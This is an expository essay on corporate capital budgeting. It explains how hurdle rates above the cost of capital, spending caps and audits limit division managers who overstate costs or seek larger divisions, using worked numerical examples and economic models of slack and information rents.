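# Capital Rationing and High Hurdle Rates as Checks on Divisions That Overstate Their Needs

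## Why a division asks for more capital than it needs

Capital rationing means turning down profitable investments. Suppose a food company's bakery division wants to build a packing line that costs $10 million today, brings in $11.22 million one year later, and is worthless after that. Investors could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere at the same risk, so the company's cost of capital is 10 percent. Discounted at that rate, the receipts are worth $11.22 million ÷ 1.10 = $10.2 million today. Subtracting the $10 million outlay leaves a net present value (NPV) of $200,000, which is how much richer the line would make the company's owners.

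The company still turns the line down, because it funds only projects with an expected return of at least 13 percent and the line returns 12.2 percent. This minimum is called the hurdle rate, and its excess over the cost of capital, here three percentage points, is the hurdle premium. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, collected the rates that large firms mentioned on conference calls with analysts and found that hurdle rates averaged three percentage points above the cost of capital. In standard theory there would be no premium, since a company that wants to maximize its value funds every project with a positive NPV.

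Part of that gap may have mundane causes, such as a company leaving its hurdle rate unchanged for years while interest rates fall. But one family of economic models gives a company a reason to refuse the packing line even when it knows that such lines are profitable. In these models, the company gives up the $200,000 because a stricter rule changes what its divisions ask for.

### What the division knows

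Large companies mostly separate the people who run a business from the people who allocate its money. In *Microanalytic Business History*, the economist Williamson describes the arrangement that du Pont and Sloan worked out, in which a general office monitors semi-autonomous divisions, each with its own product, brand or region, and moves cash toward the uses with the highest yield. He likens this arrangement to a miniature capital market. Capital-budgeting models call the general office headquarters. It owns the budget and decides what to fund, while a division proposes projects and spends what it gets.

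Suppose headquarters and the division's manager both know what the packing line will bring in, but only the manager, who has talked to the suppliers and walked the site, knows what it costs to build. If headquarters follows the textbook rule of approving anything with a positive NPV, it will approve any request up to $10.2 million. A manager who can build the line for $10 million will therefore ask for $10.2 million, as will one who can build it for $9.7 million, and headquarters cannot tell the two requests apart. The line gets built and is worth building, but on paper its NPV to the owners is zero because the division has absorbed the difference between the request and the true cost.

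Headquarters could send in auditors, but on a new kind of project the auditors may not know the right figure either. Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, studied this problem in the armed services' dealings with weapons makers. He argued that uncertainty makes a wide range of cost figures defensible, and that the figure the two sides settle on depends on how hard each pushes. He doubted that ignorance alone puts a buyer at a disadvantage, since nearly every buyer knows less than the seller, but he thought government negotiators had little reason to push. His remedy was to split a large task into parts and contract for them separately, so that each part had a narrower range of defensible figures. The argument is partly conjecture, as he admitted, but it suggests that padding should be worst where the work is least familiar. The capital-budgeting models mostly leave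 out bargaining and let headquarters set the terms.

### Two motives for asking too much

In one group of models, the manager keeps any funding above the true cost, and this excess is called slack. Antle and Eppen (1985), in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, define it as the resources a unit receives beyond the minimum necessary for its tasks, and theirs is the model that ties slack to high hurdle rates. Slack usually takes ordinary forms, such as a comfortable deadline, a contingency fund that nobody returns, or two more engineers than the job requires.

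Defense contracts show the motive at work, because there the terms are on paper. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract the government reimburses all costs and adds a set fee, so a contractor who eases the pressure to economize gives up no profit. Incentive contracts were the Pentagon's cure. The contractor and the government agree on a target cost, and the contractor keeps a share of any saving below it:

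profit = target fee + sharing rate × (target cost − actual cost)

Suppose the fee is $5 million, the sharing rate is 20 percent and the true expected cost is $100 million. The contractor earns $5 million if the target is honest, but a target of $110 million earns it $7 million for the same work, and the government records a $10 million saving that never happened. Williamson suspected that inflated targets lay behind the official figures. Between 1961 and 1965, cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts fell from 38 percent to 9.5 percent of total awards, and the Secretary of Defense reported that each dollar shifted to other contracts had saved ten cents. The estimate was about ten cents three years in a row, which Williamson found hard to believe. He had no measure of how far the targets had risen, so this is a reason to doubt the savings but doesn't prove they were false.

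The same contracts also gave contractors reasons to ask for too little. Under cost-plus terms, a contractor tended to understate the cost to win the work, then get the rest of the money through amendments. The services might quietly go along, since a program that looks cheap is easier to get through a budget. A division that can ask for more capital after a project has begun has the same temptation to understate its needs. The models of padding therefore suit cases in which the first grant is final or nearly final.

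In the other group of models, the manager gets an empire benefit, which is a gain from running a larger division, whatever the investment earns. Suppose that the bakery manager also proposes a $5 million extension to the packing line that will bring in $5.25 million after a year, for a 5 percent return and an NPV of about −$227,000. The manager knows this but tells headquarters to expect $5.7 million. All $5 million goes into steel and machinery and nobody pockets any of it, but the manager ends up with a bigger plant, more staff and perhaps a better claim to promotion.

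Both motives appear in Williamson's early work. His dissertation, *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior* (1964), assumes that managers who effectively control a firm maximize their own utility, of which profit is only one part. Williamson (1972), in *Managerial Discretion Models*, builds utility functions around what he calls expense preference, a liking for certain kinds of spending. In the work on defense contracting, the things managers value besides profit are staff and "operating slack", his term for leisure on the job. Staff is useful as well as pleasant to have. The armed services awarded contracts partly on a firm's stock of plant and skills, so engineers hired on one contract helped win the next, which could give a manager a practical reason to want a larger division.

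The best-known statement of the size motive is Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). Jensen argued that managers have reason to grow their firms past the optimal size because growth puts more resources under their control and because their pay rises with sales. He was mainly criticizing top managers at headquarters, but he added that companies that reward middle managers with promotions instead of yearly bonuses need growth to supply the new posts.

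Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. The industry by then needed to shrink, yet it kept exploring at average returns below the cost of capital. One study Jensen cites estimated that what 30 large firms found in 1982–84 had a present value of between less than 60 and 90 cents for each dollar spent. Managers who had misjudged the future oil price might have done the same, but that explanation fits the share prices less well. In 1975–81 an oil company's stock tended to fall when it announced more exploration, while other industrial firms' stocks tended to rise when they announced new investment. This suggests that investors doubted the spending at the time, which is decent evidence that oil companies invested too much, but weaker evidence that they did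 so because managers wanted to run larger companies.

The two motives call for different models because different limits restrain them. A manager who wants slack cares about the gap between the grant and the true cost. A hurdle rate shrinks that gap by lowering the most headquarters will pay for a given stream of receipts. If the manager instead wants size, the total matters, and the manager will forecast whatever return clears the hurdle (the $5.7 million above is a return of 14 percent, safely over 13). Unless a missed forecast has consequences, raising the hurdle only raises the forecast. Models of empire building therefore use a spending cap, a fixed limit on what a division may invest in a period, which holds regardless of what the manager claims. A cap is less suited to controlling slack, since a padded request for a cheap project may easily fit under it.

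The two motives also cause different kinds of damage. Slack in its simplest form moves money from the owners to the division without harming the project. The bakery extension destroys $227,000 of the owners' wealth, and the manager's enjoyment of it may be worth far less. Real managers surely have some of both motives. The models separate them mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, and advice from a model of one motive needs checking before anyone applies it to a manager with the other.

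### Rationing by lenders and rationing by headquarters

A company may also refuse the packing line because it cannot raise the $10 million. Lenders cannot always tell safe borrowers from risky ones. If they raise the interest rate to cover the risk, the safe borrowers leave first, so past some point lenders prefer to refuse credit rather than charge more. Selling new shares is similarly hard, because buyers suspect that managers sell when the shares are overpriced. Outsiders impose this kind of rationing against the company's wishes.

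Headquarters can instead ration capital by choice, declining a project even though it has the money or could raise it at 10 percent. An unexpected $50 million would distinguish this from rationing imposed by lenders. If lenders were the obstacle, the company would build the packing line, but if the refusal was policy, it would keep to its rule and return the cash to investors. Rationing is clearly a choice when a company turns down the packing line despite having what Jensen calls free cash flow, meaning cash beyond what all its positive-NPV projects require.

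The hurdle rate alone does not show which kind of rationing is happening. Gormsen and Huber find a wider gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital at firms with financial constraints, organizational constraints, little competition, or firm-specific risks. From here on, "capital rationing" means the kind a firm chooses.

### The shadow price of a scarce budget

Suppose headquarters has set aside $30 million for the year and has four proposals, each costing $10 million and paying out after one year. Assume for now that it knows all the true figures.

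| Project | Receipts after one year | NPV at 10 percent | NPV per dollar spent | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | $11.99 million | $900,000 | 9 cents | 19.9% |
| Delivery vans | $11.66 million | $600,000 | 6 cents | 16.6% |
| Ovens | $11.44 million | $400,000 | 4 cents | 14.4% |
| Packing line | $11.22 million | $200,000 | 2 cents | 12.2% |

With a fixed budget, headquarters should rank projects by NPV per dollar, so it funds the first three and not the packing line. Another $10 million would add $200,000 of value, or 2 cents per dollar. Those 2 cents are the budget's shadow price, the value per dollar of the best unfunded use. A dollar spent on ovens therefore costs the company $1.02, the dollar itself plus the 2 cents of value forgone by not spending it on the packing line.

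A shadow price can be converted into a hurdle rate. A one-year project beats the best unfunded use only if it returns more than 12.2 percent (1.02 × 1.10 = 1.122). Any hurdle above 12.2 percent and up to 14.4 percent, including the 13 percent rule, selects the same three projects as the $30 million cap. As long as headquarters knows the list of projects, it can use either the cap or the hurdle to reach the same decision. The two can lead to different decisions when the list changes. If a fifth $10 million project with a return of 14 percent is added, headquarters funds it under the 13 percent hurdle and spends $40 million in total. Under the cap, headquarters leaves the new project unfunded, and the shadow price rises to about 3.6 cents.

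If lenders imposed the $30 million limit, capital is actually scarce, and $100,000 of slack in the oven project that the packing line could have used costs the owners $102,000. If headquarters chose the limit, it created the shadow price itself and could eliminate it by raising another $10 million. Headquarters then gives up $200,000 to discipline its divisions, which makes sense only if refusing the packing line prevents more than $200,000 of slack or wasteful expansion elsewhere.

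### Information rent, screening and commitment

An information rent is the gain a division makes because headquarters does not know its true costs or returns. A manager who can build the packing line for $9.7 million but gets $10.2 million collects a rent of $500,000. The rent is largest for the division with the lowest costs, because it can overstate them by the most.

Screening means setting terms that lead to different outcomes for divisions with different private information. At a 13 percent hurdle rate, headquarters will pay at most $11.22 million ÷ 1.13, or about $9.93 million, for the packing line. A division that can build it for $9.7 million therefore goes ahead and one that needs $10 million does not, even though headquarters doesn't know either division's true cost.

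Commitment is headquarters' ability to keep to its rule after learning that an exception would be profitable. Suppose the division with the $10 million cost opens its books after the refusal and proves its figure. Headquarters could now earn $200,000 by relenting, and commitment means that it still refuses. Refusing gives up profit in this case, but if divisions learn that a refusal leads to a second hearing, the one that can build for $9.7 million also has reason to hold out and claim high costs.

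Jensen saw the same problem between firms and their shareholders. A promise to pay out spare cash as dividends is weak because managers can cut the dividend later, whereas debt binds them because lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court. A division has no such court to hold headquarters to the hurdle rate it sets. Headquarters must rely mostly on habit and reputation to make the rate credible, which may be one reason to change it rarely. Gormsen and Huber report that most firms change their hurdle rates less than once in five years, and suggest that some hold them steady to keep their investment rules clear and stable.

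## How a high hurdle rate limits padded cost claims

*Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* derives a rule like the food company's 13 percent hurdle from the padding problem. Antle and Eppen wanted a single explanation for why divisions have slack, why headquarters rations capital, and why the stated cutoff rate for projects is often above the market rate of interest. They argue that slack and rationing both come from the manager's private information, and that a company can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. This would explain why a company strict enough to refuse good projects still gives its divisions more than they need.

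Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), in *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, asked how a firm should divide a resource when only each division's manager knows how productive it is there. They complained that in much of the existing work, divisions had no reason to prefer one allocation to another, so headquarters could simply ask and get an honest answer. In their model, a manager with more of the resource can produce the same output with less effort, and headquarters cannot observe effort. The best scheme is a schedule of internal prices. Each manager picks a price, receives the allocation that goes with it, and earns a fixed payment minus the cost of the resource at that price. In Antle and Eppen's model, the manager gains leftover money instead of saved effort, and the best scheme is simpler.

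### Who knows what, and who moves first

The food company is considering a new plant. Both sides know that its receipts are worth $120 million today, but only the manager knows what it costs to build. Headquarters believes that any cost from $80 million to $120 million is equally likely. (Figures below are in millions of dollars unless marked otherwise.)

The manager learns the plant's true cost before headquarters announces its rule. The manager then reports a cost, and headquarters pays or refuses according to the rule. If headquarters pays, the manager spends what the plant needs and keeps the rest as slack. Headquarters never finds out the true cost, even after the plant is running. The division has no money of its own, so it can't build the plant with a grant smaller than the true cost. The manager draws a fixed salary and cares only about slack.

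*Multi-stage Capital Budgeting with Delayed Consumption of Slack*, by Baiman, Heinle and Saouma, describes the same model in terms of the project's rate of return, which the manager privately knows and always wants to understate. When both sides know the project's receipts, understating the return amounts to overstating the cost.

The trade-off appears even when only two costs are possible, say 80 and 110, and both are equally likely. If headquarters will fund the expensive plant, it pays 110 in both cases, because a manager who can build for 80 will claim to need 110. It then earns 10 for certain. If it refuses to pay more than 80, it gets a plant only half the time but earns 40 on it, or 20 on average. Agreeing to pay 110 would gain headquarters 10 when the plant costs 110, but lose it 30 when the plant costs 80.

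Headquarters therefore turns down a plant with an NPV of 10, although nothing is wrong with the plant. Promising to fund it would raise the amount headquarters pays for the cheap plant, because a division with low costs could claim the higher cost. Once the true cost is known, refusals and slack always look wasteful. Antle and Eppen argue that a rule that produces both can still be the best one available to headquarters before it knows the cost.

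### Why every funded project receives the same sum

Headquarters cannot do better by matching the grant to the report. If it paid 90 to a manager who reports 90 and 100 to one who reports 100, every manager who can build for less than 100 would report 100. Under any rule, a manager who wants funding will send the report that brings the most money, so all funded projects receive the same sum, *t*. A manager always accepts *t* if the project costs less than that, and cannot build if it costs more. Headquarters therefore chooses only one number, which is both the grant and the highest cost it will fund.

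A lottery is the only way around this argument, but it cannot beat the best fixed cutoff. For example, headquarters could offer 100 for certain to anyone who reports a low cost, and a 50 percent chance of 110 to anyone who reports a high one. Managers with costs below 90 prefer the certain 100, and those with costs between 90 and 110 take the gamble. The managers now report differently, but everyone gets the same average result as from a coin toss between a cutoff of 90 and a cutoff of 110. Any such lottery is an average of fixed cutoffs, so at least one of those cutoffs does as well as the lottery. In Baiman and colleagues' version of the one-stage problem, too, headquarters funds a project either with certainty or not at all, and the budget equals the highest cost it is willing to fund.

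### Finding the cutoff

Let *V* be the present value of the receipts and *c* the true cost. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the cost is *t* or less, and *f*(*t*) the density, which measures how likely costs right around *t* are. Headquarters earns *V* − *t* on each project it funds, and it funds one with probability *F*(*t*):

headquarters' expected gain = (*V* − *t*) × *F*(*t*)

Raising the cutoff by a dollar has two effects. It brings in projects whose cost lies just above the old cutoff, which happens with probability *f*(*t*), and each of those earns *V* − *t*. It also adds a dollar to the grant of every project that headquarters would have funded anyway, which happens with probability *F*(*t*). Headquarters should raise the cutoff until the two effects balance:

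(*V* − *t*) × *f*(*t*) = *F*(*t*), or *V* − *t* = *F*(*t*)/*f*(*t*)

A project therefore gets funding only if

*V* − *c* ≥ *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

The left side is the project's NPV at its true cost. Under the textbook rule it would only have to be positive. The right side is the extra slack that headquarters must hand to cheaper projects for each additional project it funds at cost *c*. It is large when many cheaper projects would share in the higher grant and few new ones would come in. (The step from the second line to the third needs *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) to rise with *c*, as it does for most distributions in common use. Otherwise several cutoffs may satisfy the equation, and headquarters has to compare them.)

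Economists call *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) the virtual cost. Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025), in *Robust Procurement*, use it for a buyer whose supplier has private costs, and the same logic applies. The buyer acts as if each unit cost more than it does, because buying from a high-cost supplier raises the rent of all lower-cost ones. Dutta and Reichelstein (2000), in *Controlling Investment Decisions*, derive the corresponding rule for project profitability. The manager knows how profitable a project is, but headquarters sees only total cash flow, so a manager with a good project can meet a given cash target with less work. Headquarters then requires a positive "virtual NPV", the actual NPV minus a term for the manager's expected rent, and so gives up marginally profitable projects. The rent term is zero for the most profitable project.

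In the plant example, *F*(*c*) is (*c* − 80)/40 and *f*(*c*) is 1/40, so their ratio is *c* − 80. The rule becomes 120 − *c* ≥ *c* − 80, which holds for costs up to 100. A plant that costs 110 has an NPV of 10 but fails the test, because *c* − 80 is 30.

| Cutoff | Share of plants funded | Headquarters' gain | Manager's slack | NPV lost in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 25% | 7.5 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
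| 100 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 110 | 75% | 7.5 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 120 | 100% | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The figures in each row are averages over all possible costs and add up to 20, the surplus the company could earn if headquarters knew the cost. At the best cutoff, headquarters gets half of this surplus, the manager keeps a quarter, and a quarter is lost because headquarters refuses some plants worth building. If headquarters funds every request at 120, it builds every plant worth building, but the owners gain nothing.

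In the table, headquarters and the manager together have 20 when headquarters funds everything and 15 at the cutoff of 100. Rationing serves the owners by reducing this total to give them a larger part of it. Anyone who counts the manager's slack as a benefit rather than a loss would object to the rule. The objection is weaker if the slack consists of idle staff and unused equipment that nobody thinks are worth what they cost.

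A high hurdle rate limits padded cost claims only if the company can commit to it. According to *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment*, high hurdle rates and fixed budgets both need something to stop the company from investing more afterwards.

### From a cutoff to a hurdle rate

A cost cutoff of 100 on receipts with a present value of 120 means that each dollar of cost must bring in $1.20 of present value. The hurdle rate that produces this cutoff depends on how long the project lasts. Suppose the cost of capital is 10 percent. If the plant pays everything after one year, the receipts are 132 and the hurdle rate is 32 percent. If it instead pays 12 a year forever, the present value is still 120, but the hurdle rate is 12 percent. The same cutoff therefore requires a premium over the cost of capital of 22 percentage points in the first case and 2 points in the second.

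The model therefore gives little support to a single hurdle rate for the whole company. A flat 13 percent hurdle requires about $1.03 of value per dollar from a one-year project and $1.30 from a permanent one. That makes sense only if headquarters knows much less about the costs of long-lived projects, or if it finds one simple number easier to defend. This difference also makes it hard to infer the extent of padding from a reported hurdle premium, because a gap of three percentage points could reflect mild or severe discipline depending on the project's life.

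### When headquarters should not ration at all

The extra term is largest at the highest possible cost. If even the most expensive project passes the test, headquarters should fund everything. With costs uniform between *a* and *b*, the term at the top is *b* − *a*, so the condition is *V* − *b* ≥ *b* − *a*, or

*V* ≥ 2*b* − *a*

The least profitable project's NPV must be at least as large as the difference between the highest and lowest possible costs. If it is smaller, the best cutoff is halfway between *V* and the lowest cost, (*V* + *a*)/2.

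For the plant, 2*b* − *a* is 160. If the receipts are worth 150 instead of 120, headquarters should still set the cutoff at 115 and refuse the most expensive eighth of possible plants, even though every one has an NPV of at least 30. Headquarters gains only slightly, earning 30.6 on average instead of the 30 it would earn by paying 120 in every case. The refusals lose about 4.1 of NPV on average.

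The packing line from the earlier examples gives a similar result. Its receipts are worth $10.2 million. Suppose its cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $9.7 million to $10 million. The best cutoff is then $9.95 million, which is a hurdle rate of 12.8 percent, close to the company's 13. Headquarters gains about $208,000 on average. It would gain nothing under the textbook rule, and $200,000 by paying every division a flat $10 million. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from headquarters knowing that no packing line costs more than $10 million. Refusing good projects adds only about $8,000 and costs the company $37,500 in lost NPV.

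This weakens the practical case for rationing. When projects are clearly profitable at any plausible cost, a ceiling on grants provides most of the protection against padding, and headquarters can set it high enough to fund every division. Strict rationing is worthwhile when costs could reach or exceed the project's value, as in the 80-to-120 example.

The condition also implies that headquarters should favor projects whose costs it can predict. Compare the plant with a warehouse whose receipts are also worth 120 and whose cost is anywhere from 95 to 105. Both have an average cost of 100 and an average NPV of 20. But 2*b* − *a* is only 115 for the warehouse, so headquarters funds it at 105, whatever cost the division reports, and earns 15, compared with 10 for the plant. In *Selection from Many Investments with Managerial Private Information*, Antle, Bogetoft and Stark (1999) analyze a company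 that can choose one of several projects whose costs the manager knows. Headquarters sets a cost target for each, picks the one whose reported cost is lowest relative to its target, and pays the target. They find that this rule can favor projects with less variable costs and does not always pick the project with the highest NPV.

Antle and colleagues find that when the company can build more than one project, headquarters often earns more by considering requests together than one by one. With two independent projects it always does, provided that it would ration both if it considered them separately. For two plants like the one above, under the same manager, separate cutoffs of 100 earn headquarters 20 in total. A single take-it-or-leave-it budget of about 207 for the pair earns it 21.8, and both plants get built two-thirds of the time. A high cost at one plant tends to offset a low cost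 at the other, so headquarters can predict the total cost more accurately than the cost of either plant. Antle and colleagues see this as an advantage of reviewing capital requests together once a year, as companies commonly do.

### Risk neutrality

Headquarters in this model cares only about its average gain. A risk-averse headquarters would ration less, because a lower cutoff earns it more if the division accepts but raises the chance that the division cannot accept and headquarters earns nothing. If headquarters valued a gain by its square root, for instance, its best cutoff for the plant would rise from 100 to about 107.

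The argument against lotteries depends on the manager's attitude to risk. A cautious manager will accept a smaller certain grant to avoid a gamble on a larger one, so headquarters may be able to use the gamble as a threat and do better than it would with any single cutoff. Attitude to risk does not affect a fixed cutoff, because the manager knows both the cost and the grant before deciding.

In Dutta and Reichelstein's model, a manager's caution has the opposite effect and raises the hurdle rate. The manager's pay depends on cash flow, so a risky project makes that pay risky, and headquarters has to compensate the manager for bearing the risk. Headquarters therefore funds fewer risky projects. Dropping the assumption of risk neutrality can thus make the best rule looser or stricter, depending on who bears the risk.

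### No audit

An audit that revealed the true cost would remove the problem, but Baiman and colleagues doubt that ordinary audits can reveal it. Auditors easily catch a manager who spends project money on vacations, but they have more trouble telling necessary equipment, staff and consultants from unnecessary ones, because both look like proper expenses.

Even a rough audit would help a good deal. If it showed only whether the plant costs more or less than 100, headquarters would pay 100 for a plant that costs less and set a cutoff of 110 for one that costs more. Its average gain would rise from 10 to 12.5, and the average NPV lost by refusing plants would fall from 5 to 1.25. The manager's average slack would also rise, from 5 to 6.25, because headquarters would approve more plants.

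### No pay for honesty

Headquarters could also pay managers to report their true costs. A manager who can build the plant for 80 gives up 20 of slack by admitting it, so the bonus for admitting it must be 20. Headquarters then spends 80 on the plant and 20 on the bonus, the same 100 as before. *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design*, by Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, makes the general point that a fixed salary with a complete funding contract gives the same result as allowing pay contracts.

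This holds because the manager in the model values a dollar of slack as much as a dollar of pay. Many real managers would surely trade a dollar of spare staff or nicer offices for less than a dollar in cash. Suppose a dollar of slack is worth 50 cents to the manager. Headquarters can then pay the true cost plus a bonus of half the slack that the manager could have had. The extra term in the rule falls by half:

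*V* − *c* ≥ 0.5 × *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

The cutoff for the plant rises to about 107, headquarters' average gain rises from 10 to 13.3, and the NPV lost by refusing projects falls from 5 to 2.2. If managers valued slack at 10 cents on the dollar, hardly any rationing would remain. The case for rationing is strongest in the standard model partly because that model assumes managers value slack as much as money.

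The model also assumes that the manager does no useful work beyond reporting a cost. *Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* lets output depend on the manager's effort as well as on capital, and assumes everyone is risk-neutral. Some rationing is still best if effort and capital are substitutes, but other results are possible if each makes the other more productive.

### A known distribution of costs

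To use the formula, headquarters needs *F* and *f*, but it may know little about either. *Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) points out that buyers often lack reliable cost distributions, particularly when products are new, when purchases span very different settings, and when technology or input prices change fast. Headquarters may not know the receipts any better. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that chief financial officers consider only about the first two years of their forecasts reliable, although many companies plan five or ten years ahead. Padding should be worst in these cases, so the formula is hardest to apply where it would be most useful.

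Headquarters loses more by underestimating a plant's costs than by overestimating them. If it sets its cutoff at 100 and the plant's true range is 80 to 100, it loses nothing, because 100 is the best cutoff for that range too. If the true range is 100 to 120, headquarters refuses almost every plant and earns nothing, when a cutoff of 110 would have earned it 5. A company that underestimates its costs will ration capital far too tightly, and it will not easily notice, because refused projects produce no results to examine.

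One response is to choose the rule with the best guaranteed result. Mishra and colleagues study a buyer who has an estimate of the distribution but must first satisfy a skeptical authority that looks at the worst case. If only the costs are in doubt, the buyer should purchase more from high-cost suppliers than under the usual formula, because such suppliers may be more common than estimated. For the plant worth 150, which is either built or not, a grant of 120 guarantees headquarters 30 whatever the cost, while a cutoff of 115 guarantees nothing. If the original estimate was right, choosing 120 costs headquarters only 0.6 on average. When the value of the purchase is also in doubt, however, Mishra and colleagues find that guarding against the worst case can mean buying less from suppliers with intermediate costs.

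Hu and colleagues don't use worst-case profit to choose a rule in their own problem, because if a project might turn out worthless, the safest rule is never to invest. They use regret instead, which is how much more headquarters could have earned with full information. For the plant worth 120, a cutoff of *t* can cause a regret of up to *t* − 80 through slack and up to 120 − *t* through a refusal. The largest possible regret is smallest when the two are equal, at a cutoff of 100. The uniform distribution gave the same cutoff, so headquarters can arrive at it without believing that all costs are equally likely.

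Headquarters can reduce its largest possible regret further by drawing the cutoff at random. *Pricing without Priors* (Bergemann and Schlag, 2008) solves the mirror-image problem of a seller who knows only the range of what a buyer might pay. The seller should draw the price at random from a range that excludes the lowest prices, which shuts out the buyers with the lowest valuations. For the plant, headquarters would draw the cutoff from between 80 and about 105, which lowers the largest possible regret from 20 to about 14.7. Plants that cost more than about 105 never get funding. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar barrier when the size of the investment is in question. A low default amount is always available, but the manager cannot choose a modest increase above it and has discretion only over larger amounts.

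If headquarters does not know the distribution, its choice therefore depends on whether it minds repeated refusals more than overpaying. It should fund every plant worth 150 if it wants a guaranteed profit, but still refuse the most expensive of them if it wants to limit regret.

Bergemann and colleagues offer a rule that the buyer can use without knowing the distribution of costs. The buyer pays the supplier a fixed share of the purchase's value to the buyer, and the supplier decides how much to deliver. The right share guarantees the buyer a certain fraction of the surplus attainable under full information. That fraction falls from nearly 100 percent to about 37 percent as the buyer's demand becomes more sensitive to price. The guarantee depends on the supplier being able to deliver less when costs are high. A division that could build half a plant would have that option. If the choice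 is one whole plant or none, a fixed share of the value is another cutoff, and headquarters gets nothing when the cost is slightly above it.

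## How a spending cap limits managers who want larger divisions

A cost cutoff limits padding because a division cannot build a plant for less than it costs. A manager who wants a larger division is harder to restrain, because they always want more money, whatever the project earns, and will say whatever gets them more.

Liu (2026), in *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review*, shows that when headquarters has only managers' requests to rely on, it can do no better than give every project the same sum, set to suit the average project. Headquarters wants to give better projects more money, but only the manager knows how good a project is, and, as with padded costs, every manager sends whichever report brings the most money.

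A later review of the project helps a little. Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and headquarters would like to spend $1 million per point of quality in each of two years. The project is reviewed after the first year, and its percentage chance of passing equals its quality, so a project of quality 70 passes 70 percent of the time. Under the best rule in Liu's model, a manager who claims a quality of 100 gets $60 million in the first year, then $60 million after a good review or $20 million after a bad one. A manager who claims zero gets $40 million in the first year, then $80 million or $40 million. The smaller second-year grants offset the larger first one, so no manager gains by exaggerating. But compared with giving everyone $50 million and adjusting only after the review, this rule cuts headquarters' average squared error by just 4 percent.

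### Freedom below a cap

A spending cap lets a manager choose any amount up to the limit. A manager who always wants more will spend the whole cap on every project, so the cap works like a fixed grant. Real managers probably care about profit too, if only because a line of business that loses money embarrasses whoever proposed it. Such a manager wants to spend more than the owners would, but not without limit, and will sometimes spend less than the cap, in which case the amount spent reflects what the manager knows.

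*Random Cap* (Jia 2026) gives an example that can be restated in dollars. Suppose the amount the manager would choose is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 million to $200 million, and the owners would always prefer to spend $10 million less. The owners' loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount they want and the amount the manager spends. The best cap is $180 million. Without the cap, the managers who hit it would have spent between $180 million and $200 million, so the owners want them to spend between $170 million and $190 million, and the middle of that range is $180 million.

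The table compares the best cap to complete freedom and to the best fixed grant at three levels of disagreement. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference.

| Owners want to spend less by | Best cap | Typical error, fixed grant | Typical error, complete freedom | Typical error, best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $180 million | $29 million | $10 million | $9 million |
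| $30 million | $140 million | $29 million | $30 million | $23 million |
| $50 million | $100 million | $29 million | $50 million | $29 million |

A spending cap is most useful when the manager and the owners disagree moderately about how much to spend. Headquarters hardly needs the cap when they nearly agree. When they disagree by $50 million, the best cap is the least that any manager would spend, so it leaves the manager no freedom.

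A menu of permitted amounts can sometimes work better than a plain cap. Suppose the manager would choose either $150 million or $200 million, and the owners again want $10 million less. If headquarters permits only $140 million or $190 million, the manager picks whichever is closer to the preferred amount, which is what the owners want in either case. No cap can do this, since one high enough to allow $190 million also lets a manager who prefers $150 million spend that much. But leaving a gap between permitted amounts helps only when the pattern of projects is unusual. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, explain that if headquarters forbids a middle range, some managers who would have chosen an amount inside it move down to its lower edge and others move up to its upper edge. For most commonly used distributions, the extra spending by those who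 move up outweighs what headquarters saves on the others.

Jia finds that if headquarters knows only the average of the amounts managers would choose, a random cap protects it against the worst distribution of those amounts better than any fixed cap. Headquarters draws the cap by lottery, announces it, and lets the manager choose any amount below it. The more the manager wants to spend beyond what the owners want, the lower and more variable the cap should be. Jia concedes that outright lotteries over caps are uncommon.

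### Audits of requests above the limit

Harris and Raviv (1996), in *The Capital Budgeting Process*, study a manager who always gains from more capital, so letting the manager choose any amount below the cap does not help. They instead give the division an initial spending limit and let the manager request more at the risk of a costly audit, which reveals the project's true productivity. Their model has three levels of productivity, and headquarters can audit requests with some probability instead of auditing every one.

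Suppose a good project deserves $100 million and a mediocre one $60 million, and the manager's benefit is proportional to the division's size. Headquarters sets the spending limit at $60 million and audits a share of the requests for $100 million. A manager caught exaggerating gets nothing. With a mediocre project, an honest manager is certain to get $60 million, while one who exaggerates gets $100 million if not audited. The manager gains nothing by exaggerating once the chance of an audit reaches 40 percent, because a 60 percent chance of $100 million is worth no more than a certain $60 million. Headquarters then gets honest requests and saves the cost of auditing the other 60 percent of requests for $100 million.

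Headquarters can save more by bringing the two grants closer together. If the mediocre project gets $65 million and the good one $95 million, managers have less reason to exaggerate, and an audit rate of about 32 percent is enough. A small departure from the right project size costs little, because the last dollars invested barely earn more than the cost of capital, but it immediately saves money on audits. Harris and Raviv's model therefore predicts that headquarters will overinvest somewhat in mediocre projects and underinvest somewhat in good ones. A company that does both may be economizing on audits, even if it appears unable to tell its good divisions from its bad ones.

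As audits become more expensive, the two grants move closer together until both projects get $80 million and neither needs an audit. The procedure therefore becomes a hard cap when audits cost headquarters too much. Harris and Raviv (1998) similarly conclude in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* that higher management leaves more of the choice between projects to the level below when investigating proposals costs more. With two projects, it sets one initial limit for both.

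Halac and Yared study managers who want to spend more than the owners would like, but only up to a point. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets a manager either spend freely up to a threshold or request an audit and receive exactly the amount the project warrants. They call this a threshold with an escape clause. Audits ensure that large projects get the right amount and stop managers of smaller projects from claiming to have large ones. Headquarters should never audit every manager, however little an audit costs.

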